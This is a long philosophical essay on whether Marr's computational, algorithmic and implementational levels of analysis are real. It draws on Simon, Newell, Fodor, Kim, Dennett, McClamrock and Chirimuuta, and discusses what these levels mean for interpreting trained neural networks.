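# Are levels of analysis real? Cognitive science, AI and the interpretation of neural networks

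## What are levels of analysis, and what would make them real?

Cognitive science is the joint study of minds and of machines that process information. To explain a system, cognitive scientists ask what it computes and why that suits its task, what procedure it follows, and which physical parts carry out the procedure. Each kind of question, together with the kind of description that answers it, is a level of analysis. The best-known version of the scheme comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, two years after his death. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether such levels are features of the systems or of how people study them. The disagreement now extends to artificial neural networks, whose inner workings nobody designed in detail.

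### A cash register at three levels

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of that book, Marr (1982) uses a supermarket cash register as his example. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers to a single number and gives the same result whether the numbers are in Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or binary.

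Marr explains why a cash register adds rather than, say, multiplies by starting from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order of the goods doesn't affect the total, and neither does splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition, which is a slight overstatement. Adding prices in binary without ever carrying also satisfies the four conditions, read as rules of algebra, but it would give a total of zero for two items with the same price. For whole numbers of cents, addition is the only operation that also meets a further condition, that a one-cent item raises the bill by one cent. Adding this condition doesn't change the form of Marr's argument. A theorist working at the computational level states which function the machine computes and derives that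 function from the demands of the task.

The algorithmic level concerns the representations a machine uses and the procedure that operates on them. To add prices of 37 and 25 cents, a decimal procedure adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 62. A binary procedure starts from 100101 and 011001, works through six columns of 0s and 1s, and gets 111110, which is also 62. If the machine converts its binary result to decimal before printing, the receipt is the same either way. The choice still matters inside the machine, because each notation makes some facts easier to read off than others. Decimal notation shows at a glance whether a number is a power of ten, and binary does the same for powers of two.

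The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out a procedure. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) contrasts a metal wheel that has a notch for each of the ten digits with electronic circuits that store decimal digits in binary code. Both can follow the same decimal procedure, and so can a child with a pencil. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different lower-level arrangements carry out the same higher-level process. The register shows this at two levels, since several procedures compute the same sum and several materials can run the same procedure.

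Marr thought the three levels were only loosely coupled, but he never claimed that hardware was irrelevant to the choice of procedure. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory will compute it with a serial algorithm, one step after another, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will compute the same transform with an optical method that works in parallel.

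The scheme grew out of conversations between Marr and Tomaso Poggio in the spring of 1976. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that they began from his earlier work with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the fly. That work distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio first listed four levels, including one for mechanisms such as adders and memories and another for the components beneath them. By 1982 Marr had merged those two.

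Zenon Pylyshyn, another cognitive scientist, set out a similar scheme in 1984. Its semantic level covers what a person's mental states are about, its symbolic (or syntactic) level covers the processing of symbols, and its biological (or physical) level covers the brain. McClamrock pairs these with Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. But Kersten, West and Brook point out in *Leveling the Field* that the two schemes differ in purpose, since Marr sorts questions while Pylyshyn sorts generalisations. Pylyshyn recognises a separate level where a regularity can be stated in one vocabulary but not in that of any lower level.

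### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Scientists also use "level" for a rank in a hierarchy of parts and wholes, which Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) distinguish from Marr's use. In these levels of organisation, molecules make up neurons, and neurons make up brain areas. Similarly, in a mechanical register, teeth are parts of wheels, wheels are parts of an adding mechanism, and the mechanism is part of the register. Marr's levels are instead different descriptions of the same system. Over the same few seconds, one register can be described as adding numbers, carrying digits or turning wheels.

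The two notions are easy to confuse because a person who moves down Marr's levels often starts looking at smaller parts as well. McClamrock shows that one move can happen without the other. Programmers can write for a processor in machine code, which consists of raw numbers, or in assembly language, which replaces those numbers almost one for one with short labels. The pieces are the same size in both. But the same number may be a command at one place in a program and a piece of data at another, and the assembly version shows which. Going from machine code to assembly therefore changes the description from a part's local properties to its job in the whole, without moving up or down a hierarchy of parts.

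McClamrock holds that we have to study a system to find out how many levels of organisation it has. At each level, an investigator can ask what procedure is running, what the parts contribute to the whole, and what carries out the basic steps.

So a single neuron can be studied at all three of Marr's levels. Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye towards the brain. Each responds to light in a small round patch of the visual field, and in many of them light at the centre of the patch excites the cell while light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. At the implementational level, an anatomist traces the receptors and synapses that produce this response. At the algorithmic level, the cell takes a weighted average of the brightness at the centre and subtracts a weighted average of the brightness in the ring. At the computational level, the cell picks out places where brightness changes,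 which is a useful early step towards finding the edges of objects. Marr argued that the wiring explains how a ganglion cell behaves, but that we need the mathematics of filtering to understand why its patch is round and why excitation and inhibition are distributed as they are. Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, also allow that an individual neuron may compute, as may a network or a system of networks.

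### Three questions about "real"

Someone who asks whether levels are real may be asking whether the scheme applies generally, whether a particular description is faithful to what it describes, or whether one set of levels is privileged over its rivals.

Generality is the claim that the division into kinds of question applies to every information-processing system. Marr made this claim, but the number of levels he listed varied. He gave four in 1976, two in *Representing Visual Information* and three in 1982. LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field*, a textbook chapter in the same tradition, has four. Poggio's 2012 revision has five, with learning and evolution added at the top, and he concedes that any complete list is arbitrary.

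Poggio's longer list seems compatible with the generality of Marr's levels, given two of the comments printed with his paper. Keith Nishihara replied that learning has its own mathematical theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it looks like one more thing to analyse at three levels. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone would describe a system completely at a "learning" level. Both objections seem right, and they support Marr, because the longer list adds topics and his original questions come up again within each one. But this sort of generality is easy to achieve, and it doesn't show that the things being studied have layers. A detective can ask who, when and where about any burglary, but that doesn't mean burglaries have three layers.

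Fidelity concerns whether one description is true of one system, such as whether the register really works in decimal or is only conveniently described that way. Evidence can bear on this. If the tens wheel of a decimal machine sticks, the totals are wrong by multiples of ten. If one digit of a binary machine's result sticks, they are wrong by a power of two, such as 32. Marr likewise observed that different algorithms fail in different ways under strain. In 1976 he and Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed another, which Marr thought roughly correct. Their computational theory stayed the same throughout. So a description at one level can turn out to be false of a system while the description at the level above still holds.

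Fidelity also comes in degrees. McClamrock considers an adding machine that makes errors only on enormous numbers, and another that makes them on anything above 7. "It adds" is a fair idealisation of the first machine but a poor description of the second. He doubts that any general rule determines how closely a description must match what a system does.

A level is privileged if it takes priority over the others. Marr gave the computational level priority because he thought that someone who understands the problem will find the algorithm more readily than someone who starts from the hardware. This is advice about the order of research. Pillow (2024) objects that neuroscientists made basic discoveries from data that no analysis of the task had led them to expect, including the discovery of grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position. Other disputes are about whether some levels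 are needed at all. *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* (Peebles and Cooper, 2014) introduces a collection in which the philosopher John Bickle argues that molecular explanations of cognition make the algorithmic and computational levels unnecessary, while Bechtel and Shagrir maintain that each of the three levels contributes something the others cannot.

A person can say yes to one of these questions and no to another. McClamrock accepts that the three kinds of question apply generally but denies that cognition has a special set of three levels. Poggio thinks every list of levels is arbitrary, yet he wants a theory of vision to make testable predictions at the computational, algorithmic and biophysical levels. That would be pointless if descriptions at those levels could not be right or wrong about the brain. William Bechtel, in a position he developed with Cory Wright, treats the parts of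 a mechanism and their operations as real, but holds that how they are sorted into levels depends on which activity the investigator is studying.

Kersten and colleagues arrange such views between two poles, one treating levels as part of nature and the other treating them as tools of inquiry. They put Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, near the first. He called a level "a property of nature, and not just something in the head of the observer". He meant layers of components, each built from the layer below and slower than it, so his levels are closer to levels of organisation. They put Marr near the second pole. Their reading fits his division of questions but is harder to reconcile with his work on the two eyes, where he clearly thought that the brain used one algorithm and not the other.

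From here on, realism about levels means the view that a good description at a level has fidelity, in that it captures structure the system has whether or not anyone describes it. A realist can accept more than one correct set of levels. Pragmatism about levels is the view that investigators choose levels to suit their purposes and limits, and that levels should be judged by how well they serve them. Realists tend to appeal to regularities that only a higher-level description reveals, while pragmatists tend to appeal to the role of human interests in choosing a description. Both can agree that someone repairing the mechanical register should think of it in decimal. The realist thinks this works because the machine had decimal structure before the repairer arrived. The pragmatist thinks the decimal description is justified by the repairs it makes possible, and that another job might call for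 another description.

### What a neural network is, and what its numbers leave open

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical procedure that runs on a computer and is made up of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero. With this rule, inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of zero, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. If the second weight were 3, the activation would be 4. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer passes its activations to the next until the last one produces the output.

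Engineers choose the layout of the network but not its weights, which number in the billions in large language models. They usually start with random weights, run the network on examples, and measure how far its output is from the desired one. A standard calculation then gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error, and the computer shifts all the weights slightly that way. During training, the computer repeats these steps a great many times. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

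A researcher who has a copy of the network can read every one of these numbers. She can also intervene, which means setting a unit to a chosen value and seeing how the output changes. No neuroscientist has such access to a brain. In a very small network, this access is enough to answer nearly every question about how it works. Suppose two networks each add two prices. In the first, a single middle unit adds the prices, each with a weight of 1, and the output unit copies the result. In the second, two middle units each copy one price, and the output unit adds them. The totals always agree, but anyone who looks at the weights can see that the first network adds in its middle unit and the second in its output unit.

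Now suppose that a network with millions of weights has learned to add long numbers from examples. A researcher can predict its answer for a given input exactly from the full list of its multiplications, but she cannot see from the list alone whether the network carries digits, relies on something like a memorised table, or combines several rough estimates. The list does not specify how to group its numbers into variables and steps, so to find out she has to group them herself, for instance by treating certain patterns of activation as features of the input.

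Marr described the same difficulty in brains and computers. He thought that someone who records from single elements of an ordinary computer will probably not discover what any of them is doing. Even finding a "grandmother cell", one that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, would not show why the cell exists or how other cells produce its response. Churchland and colleagues argue that if some properties belong to the network and cannot be found at the level of single units, then complete detail about the units would still not explain how the brain works. Training adds to the difficulty, because it produces a skill without anyone having to work out a method first. Poggio wrote in 2012 that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithm the machine ends up using.

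Weights and activations also have an odd place in Marr's scheme. A network's physical implementation is the chip, and the arithmetic of weights and activations is already an algorithm that many kinds of chip can run. Yet a researcher who asks how the network adds two numbers treats that arithmetic as the machinery and looks for a further algorithm that it carries out. McClamrock allows for this by holding that another program, as well as hardware, can implement the basic steps of a procedure. Nobody disputes that the network runs the arithmetic its designers wrote, but realists and pragmatists can disagree about the further algorithm, since nobody wrote it.

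## Why think that levels are found in the system?

A full list of a system's parts doesn't show how to group them, so a realist about levels has to identify something about the parts and their connections that favours one grouping over another. Herbert Simon, an economist who worked with Newell on early artificial intelligence, pointed to differences in how strongly the parts affect each other.

### Strong and weak connections

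In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms leak a little heat, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles leak a lot. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

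A building with four cells is small enough to work out in full. Cells A1 and A2 form one pair, and B1 and B2 form another. Heat flows between neighbours in proportion to their difference in temperature, at rate 10 within a pair and at rate 0.1 between matching cells (A1 with B1, and A2 with B2). The temperature of A1 therefore changes at the rate

10 × (A2 − A1) + 0.1 × (B1 − A1),

and the other cells follow the same rule. To find how the average of pair A changes, add the equations for A1 and A2 and halve the result. The terms with 10 cancel, because whatever heat one cell loses to its partner, the partner gains. The average of pair A moves towards that of pair B at 0.1 times the gap between them, and the average of pair B moves towards that of pair A equally fast, so the gap shrinks at rate 0.2. A fraction e^(−0.2t) of it is left at time t. Subtracting the equations instead of adding them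 shows that differences within a pair shrink at a rate between 20 and 20.2.

A1 starts at 40 degrees, A2 at 20, and B1 and B2 both at 10. By time 1, the two cells in each pair agree to within a millionth of a degree, but about 82% of the gap between the pairs remains, with pair A at 28.2 degrees and pair B at 11.8. From then on, one temperature per pair describes the building as well as one per cell.

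An observer could instead group A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. The averages of these groups also follow a simple law, since the gap between them shrinks at rate 20. But at time 1 both averages are 20 degrees, while each group contains one cell at 28.2 and one at 11.8, so the average is a poor estimate of either cell's temperature. The rates of heat flow, not the observer, determine which groups have an average close to the temperatures of their members.

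The observer does choose how much error to accept. One who ignores a difference once 99% of it has gone can describe the building by pairs from about time 0.23, and by a single temperature from about time 23. A stricter standard makes both times later, but the second is still a hundred times the first, because the rates determine that ratio. If heat also flowed between the pairs at rate 10, the gap between them would shrink at rate 20, as fast as the differences within them, so there would be no period in which the description by pairs was the right one.

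Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run its behavior depends only on their overall state. Simon finds such systems throughout nature, though he admits that very few of the systems one could imagine are like this. In molecules, for instance, the bonds between atoms are much stronger than the forces between molecules.

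To explain why hierarchies are common, Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000.) Evolution likewise reaches a complex form much faster if there are stable forms along the way, so hierarchies are the complex systems that have had time to evolve.

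The story gives a reason to expect levels of organisation in things that nobody designed, but parts that were stable before they came together may interact strongly afterwards. Hora's finished watch contains the same meshing wheels as Tempus's, and if one of them jams, the hands stop. Simon also mentions exceptions to the usual arrangement. Household consumption has strong links to most sectors of an economy, and nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Someone who divides a brain into neighbourhoods may therefore miss groups of distant cells that interact strongly.

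Simon himself raises the further doubt that the world may look hierarchical because we fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't. He thinks the evolutionary argument supplies "at least half the truth" and doesn't pursue the question further. The doubt is a good reason not to assume that an unfamiliar system has levels. It is a weaker objection when someone has measured the system's interactions, since the rates in the four-cell building would be the same even if nobody found them easy to understand.

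So near-decomposability can make a higher-level description faithful to a system. But the levels it supports are levels of organisation. The average temperature of a pair doesn't represent anything, and the building isn't following a procedure. Defending realism about algorithms requires a case in which the higher level consists of symbols and operations.

### Levels that engineers build

Computers are the obvious example of a system with levels. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) lists the levels at which engineers describe them, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs. Each level has a medium, components that process it, laws for putting components together, and laws that determine how the whole behaves given its components and structure. At the program level, the medium is symbols and expressions, and the components are memories and operations. One level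 down, the medium is strings of bits, and the components include registers, small stores inside the processor.

Newell requires a level to have two definitions. The first states the level's laws without mentioning any other level. Programmers use this kind of definition when they work without knowing about circuits. The second describes how everything at that level is built from the level below. Neither definition is more basic than the other, and the two have to agree.

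Newell's argument for realism depends on a contrast between abstraction and specialisation. We can abstract from the look of any object and consider only its mass, but only specialised circuits can be described in terms of logic. Suppose a circuit turns any input below 1 volt into an output close to 5 volts, and any input above 4 volts into an output close to 0. If the input drifts from 0.2 to 0.7 volts, the output hardly changes, so a designer can call the input "0" and ignore the exact voltage. In an audio amplifier, the same drift would change the output in proportion, so an engineer couldn't ignore it and treat the voltages as bits. Newell concludes that the levels of a computer are "not just a point of view".

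This seems right about computers, for a reason close to Simon's. Small differences in voltage never matter much in the logic circuit, much as differences within a pair in the building soon stop mattering to anything else. Newell accepts that the match is imperfect. A fault in a circuit can produce behaviour that makes no sense at the level of the program. To keep this rare, engineers follow rules such as a limit on how many inputs one output may feed.

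Those rules are also a reason to be careful about applying Newell's conclusion beyond computers. Engineers work hard to keep a computer's levels apart, and a level becomes what Newell calls a technology only when people can routinely build a system from its specification. Nobody engineered the brain this way, and ordinary training doesn't require the steps between a neural network's input and output to be tidy. By Newell's standard, a description at one level doesn't guarantee that there is another level above it. His argument shows that whether a network has an algorithmic level can be a factual question, but we can't answer it by pointing to the success of computer engineering.

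Newell thought that one level, the knowledge level, applied to people as well as machines. He placed it directly above the level of programs. Its medium is knowledge, its components are an agent's goals, actions and body, and its law is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. We use this principle to predict that someone who wants to sleep will find the bedroom in her own house, without knowing how her brain stores the layout.

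But Newell pointed out four ways in which the knowledge level is unlike the levels below it. At this level, an agent has no internal structure that could explain the variety of its behaviour. A single principle governs the agent as a whole, instead of local laws governing its parts. Knowledge has no passive physical form that someone could point to, as they could to a stored string of bits. And a description at this level often does not determine what happens next. Newell's example is a story about a princess who has to direct her lover either to a tiger or to marriage with her rival. A complete account of what she knows and wants may not settle which she chooses.

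Newell also defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The observer's predictions may still succeed or fail because of what the agent is like, so the knowledge level isn't arbitrary. But this claim is much weaker than the one about bits. An engineer can take measurements of a logic circuit to find out why small differences in voltage don't matter. At the knowledge level, he offers only successful prediction and a promise that some symbol system lies underneath.

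### Different parts, same behaviour

Another argument for realism starts from the idea that "some system or other" will do. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state such as pain needn't be the same physical state in every creature that has it. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, pain might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer, and a state of green slime in an alien. If all of these can be pain, it is hard to see how pain could be identical to any one of them.

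Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, turned this into a defence of the special sciences, his name for every science above basic physics. In *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974), he accepts that everything psychologists study is physical, but denies that psychology must therefore reduce to physics. Suppose a special science has a law that situations of kind S bring about situations of kind T. To reduce this law, in the sense of reduction that Fodor attacks, physicists would have to match S with a physical kind P and T with a physical kind Q, and find a physical law that leads from P to Q. If S is multiply realised, they will find no single P, only a list of alternatives (P1 or P2 or P3, and so on). Each alternative may have its own physical law, but Fodor holds that the list as a whole doesn't pick out a natural kind, so a statement about it isn't a law of physics.

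One of his examples is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes and ledger entries can all be money, but they have little of physical interest in common. A version of the law stated in terms of metal, paper and ink would leave out what makes them all money.

Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares pain to jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample of jade tested so far were green jadeite, we would have no evidence about nephrite, and so little reason to believe the law that all jade is green. Kim thinks the same problem arises for pain if different kinds of physical state realise it in humans and in aliens. He argues that an instance of pain has only the causal powers of the physical state that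 realises it, so if those states differ in kind, we have no reason to expect them to behave alike. He would have scientists look for separate reductions, such as human pain to a human brain state. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, quotes and rejects Kim's verdict that multiply realised mental kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

The four-cell building shows where Kim's reasoning can go wrong. If we replace the partition in pair A with a thinner one, so that heat flows through it at rate 50, and leave pair B alone, the pairs differ inside. But the gap between their averages still shrinks at a rate of exactly 0.2, because the exchange within a pair cancels when we take the average. So two things can differ physically and still share the causal power that a higher-level law is about. We can infer little about nephrite from samples of jadeite because we have no reason to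 think the difference between the minerals is irrelevant to their colour, whereas in the building we can show that the difference between the partitions is irrelevant to the law about averages.

Kim could answer that the pairs share this power because they share something physical, their capacity for heat and the wall between them. That is true, and it counts against Fodor's claim that the higher level resists reduction. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober distinguishes two claims a reductionist might make: that physics can explain every individual event the special sciences can explain, and that it can explain every law of those sciences. He criticises the common view that multiple realisation refutes both. The building example supports him on the second claim, since the law for pairs follows from the law for cells in two lines of algebra.

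But deriving the pairs' law doesn't make the pairs less real. The structure a realist needs can be fully explained by lower levels. Fodor and Kim were arguing about whether the special sciences are independent of physics, and realism about levels is compatible with either answer.

Multiple realisation is a weaker argument when nobody has shown why the lower-level differences don't matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some reductionists now question whether mental states are multiply realised at all. The answer depends largely on how finely we describe those states. If "pain" means any state that makes an animal avoid injury, many different nervous systems produce it. If it includes how the feeling builds up, fades and affects attention, perhaps no two species share it. A pragmatist can say that the investigator decides whether this is one state or several. The realist's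 best answer is to change the lower-level parts and see which regularities persist, since the investigator doesn't control that result.

### Patterns that shorten a description

Beliefs and goals are useful for prediction even when nobody knows what realises them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this usefulness, properly understood, was enough to make them real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with a simpler case, a frame of 900 black and white dots. In a perfect "bar code" frame, each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Sending a frame by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and then listing the exceptions usually takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to name any of the 900 positions, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits, plus the few it takes to state the rule.

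By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The test allows for a lot of noise. With 225 of the dots wrong, naming the exceptions one by one would take 2,250 bits, far more than the full listing. But a more efficient code can identify the wrong dots in roughly 730 bits, so describing the data as a bar code with exceptions is still shorter than listing every dot. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, the bar code no longer shortens the description, and there is no pattern by this test.

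He then applies the idea to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and with any other number it is off. This rule determines everything that happens. It involves no motion, since cells only switch on and off where they are.

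People who watch the Game of Life soon start to talk about moving objects. The best known is the glider, an arrangement of five live cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell along and one cell down. Listing every cell of a 200 by 200 grid takes 40,000 bits, but if the grid contains only a glider, about 20 bits will record where it is, which way it is heading and which of its four shapes it has. To find its position after 400 ticks, a player can apply the rule 16 million times, or move the glider 100 cells along and 100 down. This shortcut can fail if the glider meets another arrangement, such as an eater, which destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself.

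The larger the structure, the more calculation a higher-level description can avoid. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters and program it to play chess. A self-reproducing version would take up about ten trillion cells and need a screen some three kilometres wide. An observer who recognised the chess program could predict the next arrangement of cells by asking what a good player would do in that position. Dennett thinks we do the same when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at her, without tracing the light from the brick to her eye or the signals from her eye to her muscles.

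Gliders fill a gap in Newell's argument by showing that a higher level can exist without anyone having built it in. Conway's rule refers only to cells and their neighbours, yet objects with regularities of their own appear in the game. The chess-playing computer, however, would be as carefully engineered as any on Newell's list.

It is harder to tell from a pattern in the data what produced it. Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if something in the brain had the same pattern, with the untidiness of behaviour being noise added to it. Dennett replied by generating bar-code frames using a different method. He scattered black dots so that they were densest at five places and thinned out gradually on either side. He then repeatedly chose a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp bars, though the process contained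 no instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. A close look at the edges can distinguish these frames from ordinary bar code, but the simple description saves bits in both cases.

This seriously limits what the test can establish about algorithms. Suppose a network has learned to add, and its answers fit the description "it carries digits" apart from a few errors. The pattern in its answers is real by Dennett's test. But the network might reach those answers without carrying digits, just as his second method produced bars without a rule for bars. To show that the network carries digits, a researcher has to find the pattern in its activations as well as in its output.

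Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and his critics disagreed about what kind of view this was. Peter Smith objected that a centre of gravity is only a useful simplification, while Fred Dretske objected that it is perfectly real. The paper supports both sides. Whether a shorter description of the data exists doesn't depend on who is looking, which sounds like realism. But the same data can contain several patterns, and Dennett says the choice between them is "up to the observer".

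Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich, and a realist can accept both descriptions as correct. Realism is harder to defend when Jones and Brown interpret the same woman, Ella, and credit her with different beliefs. One predicts that she will order the steak and the other that she will order the lobster. Each is sometimes right and attributes the misses to noise, and neither does better over the long run. In that case, he holds, there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

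Whether this is unstable depends on what Jones and Brown claim. If each claims only to have a method that beats chance, both can be right, and both have found structure that was there anyway. But if each claims to know what Ella believes, they contradict each other, and a realist would say at least one is wrong. Dennett moves from the first kind of claim to the second when he lets successful prediction settle what beliefs are. He ends by declining to call his position either realism or instrumentalism, the view that such descriptions are only tools.

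*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test because Dennett's commitment to realism is unclear. If a physical system really has a pattern, a short computer program should be able to translate between the two. In the chess-playing Game of Life, such a program could use the same few rules to read every board position from the arrangement of gliders. An observer could also match a grid of random flickering to a game of chess by listing which position it counts as at each tick. But that list would be about as long as the game itself, so the chess would come from the list and not from the grid.

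## Why think that levels are imposed by the theorist?

Several philosophers and neuroscientists think that levels depend more on the people who use them than realists admit, though none claims that cognitive scientists are finding patterns in random noise. Their objections range from doubts that there are exactly three levels to the claim that scientists always reshape what they study.

### Three questions, many layers

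McClamrock thinks that Marr treated two different changes as one. The first is decomposition, where an investigator breaks a process into smaller steps. The second is a change from describing what a part does in its surroundings to describing the part by itself. In a carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Someone who calls it just a valve has dropped the context without looking at anything smaller. When Marr goes from "adds the prices" to "writes 2 and carries 1", he makes both changes at once, because he breaks addition into steps and also switches from talking about numbers to talking about numerals.

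Once the two changes are separated, there is little reason to expect exactly three levels. If there were exactly three levels of organisation, brains would never have procedures nested inside other procedures, as computers do, and McClamrock sees no reason to believe this. The brain could have many algorithmic levels, or none if nothing in it resembles an algorithm.

He also explains why there are three kinds of question to ask at each level. Starting from a procedure, an investigator could make the grain of the description finer or coarser, or include more or less context. Those four moves, plus the starting point, would give five perspectives. But the procedure is already defined by the local form of its symbols, so she has no context left to remove until she breaks down its basic steps. And she can't sensibly combine steps into larger units until she knows what they contribute to the whole.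 This leaves one move up and one move down, which makes three perspectives including the starting point.

*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on the Brains blog, makes a similar point about brains, which have many levels between whole systems and single neurons. It also rejects a sharp division between algorithm and implementation. Not every algorithm can run on every machine, so a researcher has to know what the components can do before she can tell which algorithm they carry out.

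A 1985 dispute shows the trouble that a fixed list of levels can cause. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a network model of memory. The psychologist Donald Broadbent insisted that the usual psychological theories were at the algorithmic level, which left the network as mere implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their own model was the algorithmic one, which made it a direct rival to his. McClamrock thinks the two sides did not need to disagree, because a network can run a procedure of its own and also carry out the basic steps of a higher-level one. He still expects each description to be close enough to what the system really does, and to capture important generalisations without burying them in irrelevant detail.

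None of this makes McClamrock a pragmatist. He thinks we have to study a brain to find out how many levels it has, so investigators can get the number wrong. Some of his examples do show how much an investigator's expectations affect what she notices. Someone who thinks the heart is a noisemaker will measure the resonance of its chambers, and someone who thinks a computer is a radio transmitter will ignore the difference between its 0s and 1s. Both would be measuring real properties. But they would be wrong about what the heart does for the body and what the computer does for its user, and neither of those depends on the investigator's interests.

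### Levels inside one mechanism

Other philosophers accept levels but deny that they extend across nature. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver defines levels through mechanisms. A part is at a lower level than the whole mechanism if what the part does helps to produce what the whole does. Levels of this kind are defined only within a particular mechanism.

In the control of blood sugar, for example, the pancreas releases insulin, which prompts the liver to store sugar. The liver and the insulin are both working parts of the system that controls blood sugar, so they are one level below it, even though a liver is tens of millions of times wider than an insulin molecule. The receptor that insulin binds to is also a molecule, but it is part of a liver cell, which is part of the liver, so it is three levels below the system. There is no answer to whether this receptor is at a higher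 or lower level than a light-sensitive protein in the eye, because neither is part of the other and they don't work together in one mechanism.

On this account no "molecular level" runs through the whole body. Markus Eronen goes further in *Levels of Organization: A Deflationary Account* (2015). He finds problems even in levels of mechanism and thinks scientists can replace talk of levels with talk of composition and scale. Once we've said that the receptor is part of the liver and how many nanometres wide it is, it's unclear what we add by saying that it belongs to the molecular level.

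Angela Potochnik thinks the idea of levels also does harm. In a 2021 passage that Mazviita Chirimuuta quotes in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), she describes attachment to levels as "a failure to recognize structure we're imposing on the world". She thinks it has led people to underestimate how often causes at one scale have effects at another. Research on engrams, the physical traces of memories, gives this worry some support. According to *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, the structures that researchers call circuits and networks overlap, interact, and cut across several ranks of part and whole.

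A realist loses little by giving up universal layers. An investigator chooses to study blood sugar rather than body temperature, but she doesn't choose whether insulin is a working part of the system. If she blocks it, blood sugar rises. Similarly, the rates of heat flow in Simon's building justified describing it by pairs of cells, whether or not other buildings had a "level of pairs". But the realist can no longer infer that one system has a certain level from the fact that another system has it.

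### Are brains organised like machines?

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists took this shortcut when they borrowed their levels from machines. She points out that Marr uses only machines to explain his scheme before he applies it to nervous systems, and that he never comments on the change. She also cites Dennett's observation that the three levels match the stages of an engineering project. Engineers decide what a device should do, work out in the abstract how it could do it, and then build it, so it's no surprise that the levels are easy to find in the finished device.

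Engineers also design components so that the rest of the machine depends only on their inputs and outputs. If the brain is organised like this, neuroscientists can treat many of its parts as black boxes and ignore most of the detail.

As far as Chirimuuta can tell, the main argument that brains are organised like this is Simon's story of the watchmakers. She thinks evolution is too unlike watchmaking for the story to support that conclusion. An organ that evolved for one function often takes on others, so its parts end up serving several purposes at once. William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argue that evolution is therefore more likely to produce a "heterarchy", in which components at different levels influence each other and none has overall control.

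She adds a warning from the philosopher John Haugeland. A radio's tuner and amplifier each contain many small components but affect the rest of the radio in only a few narrowly specified ways. An arbitrary handful of connected resistors and transistors doesn't form such a unit. So even if single neurons are functional units, groups of neurons need not be.

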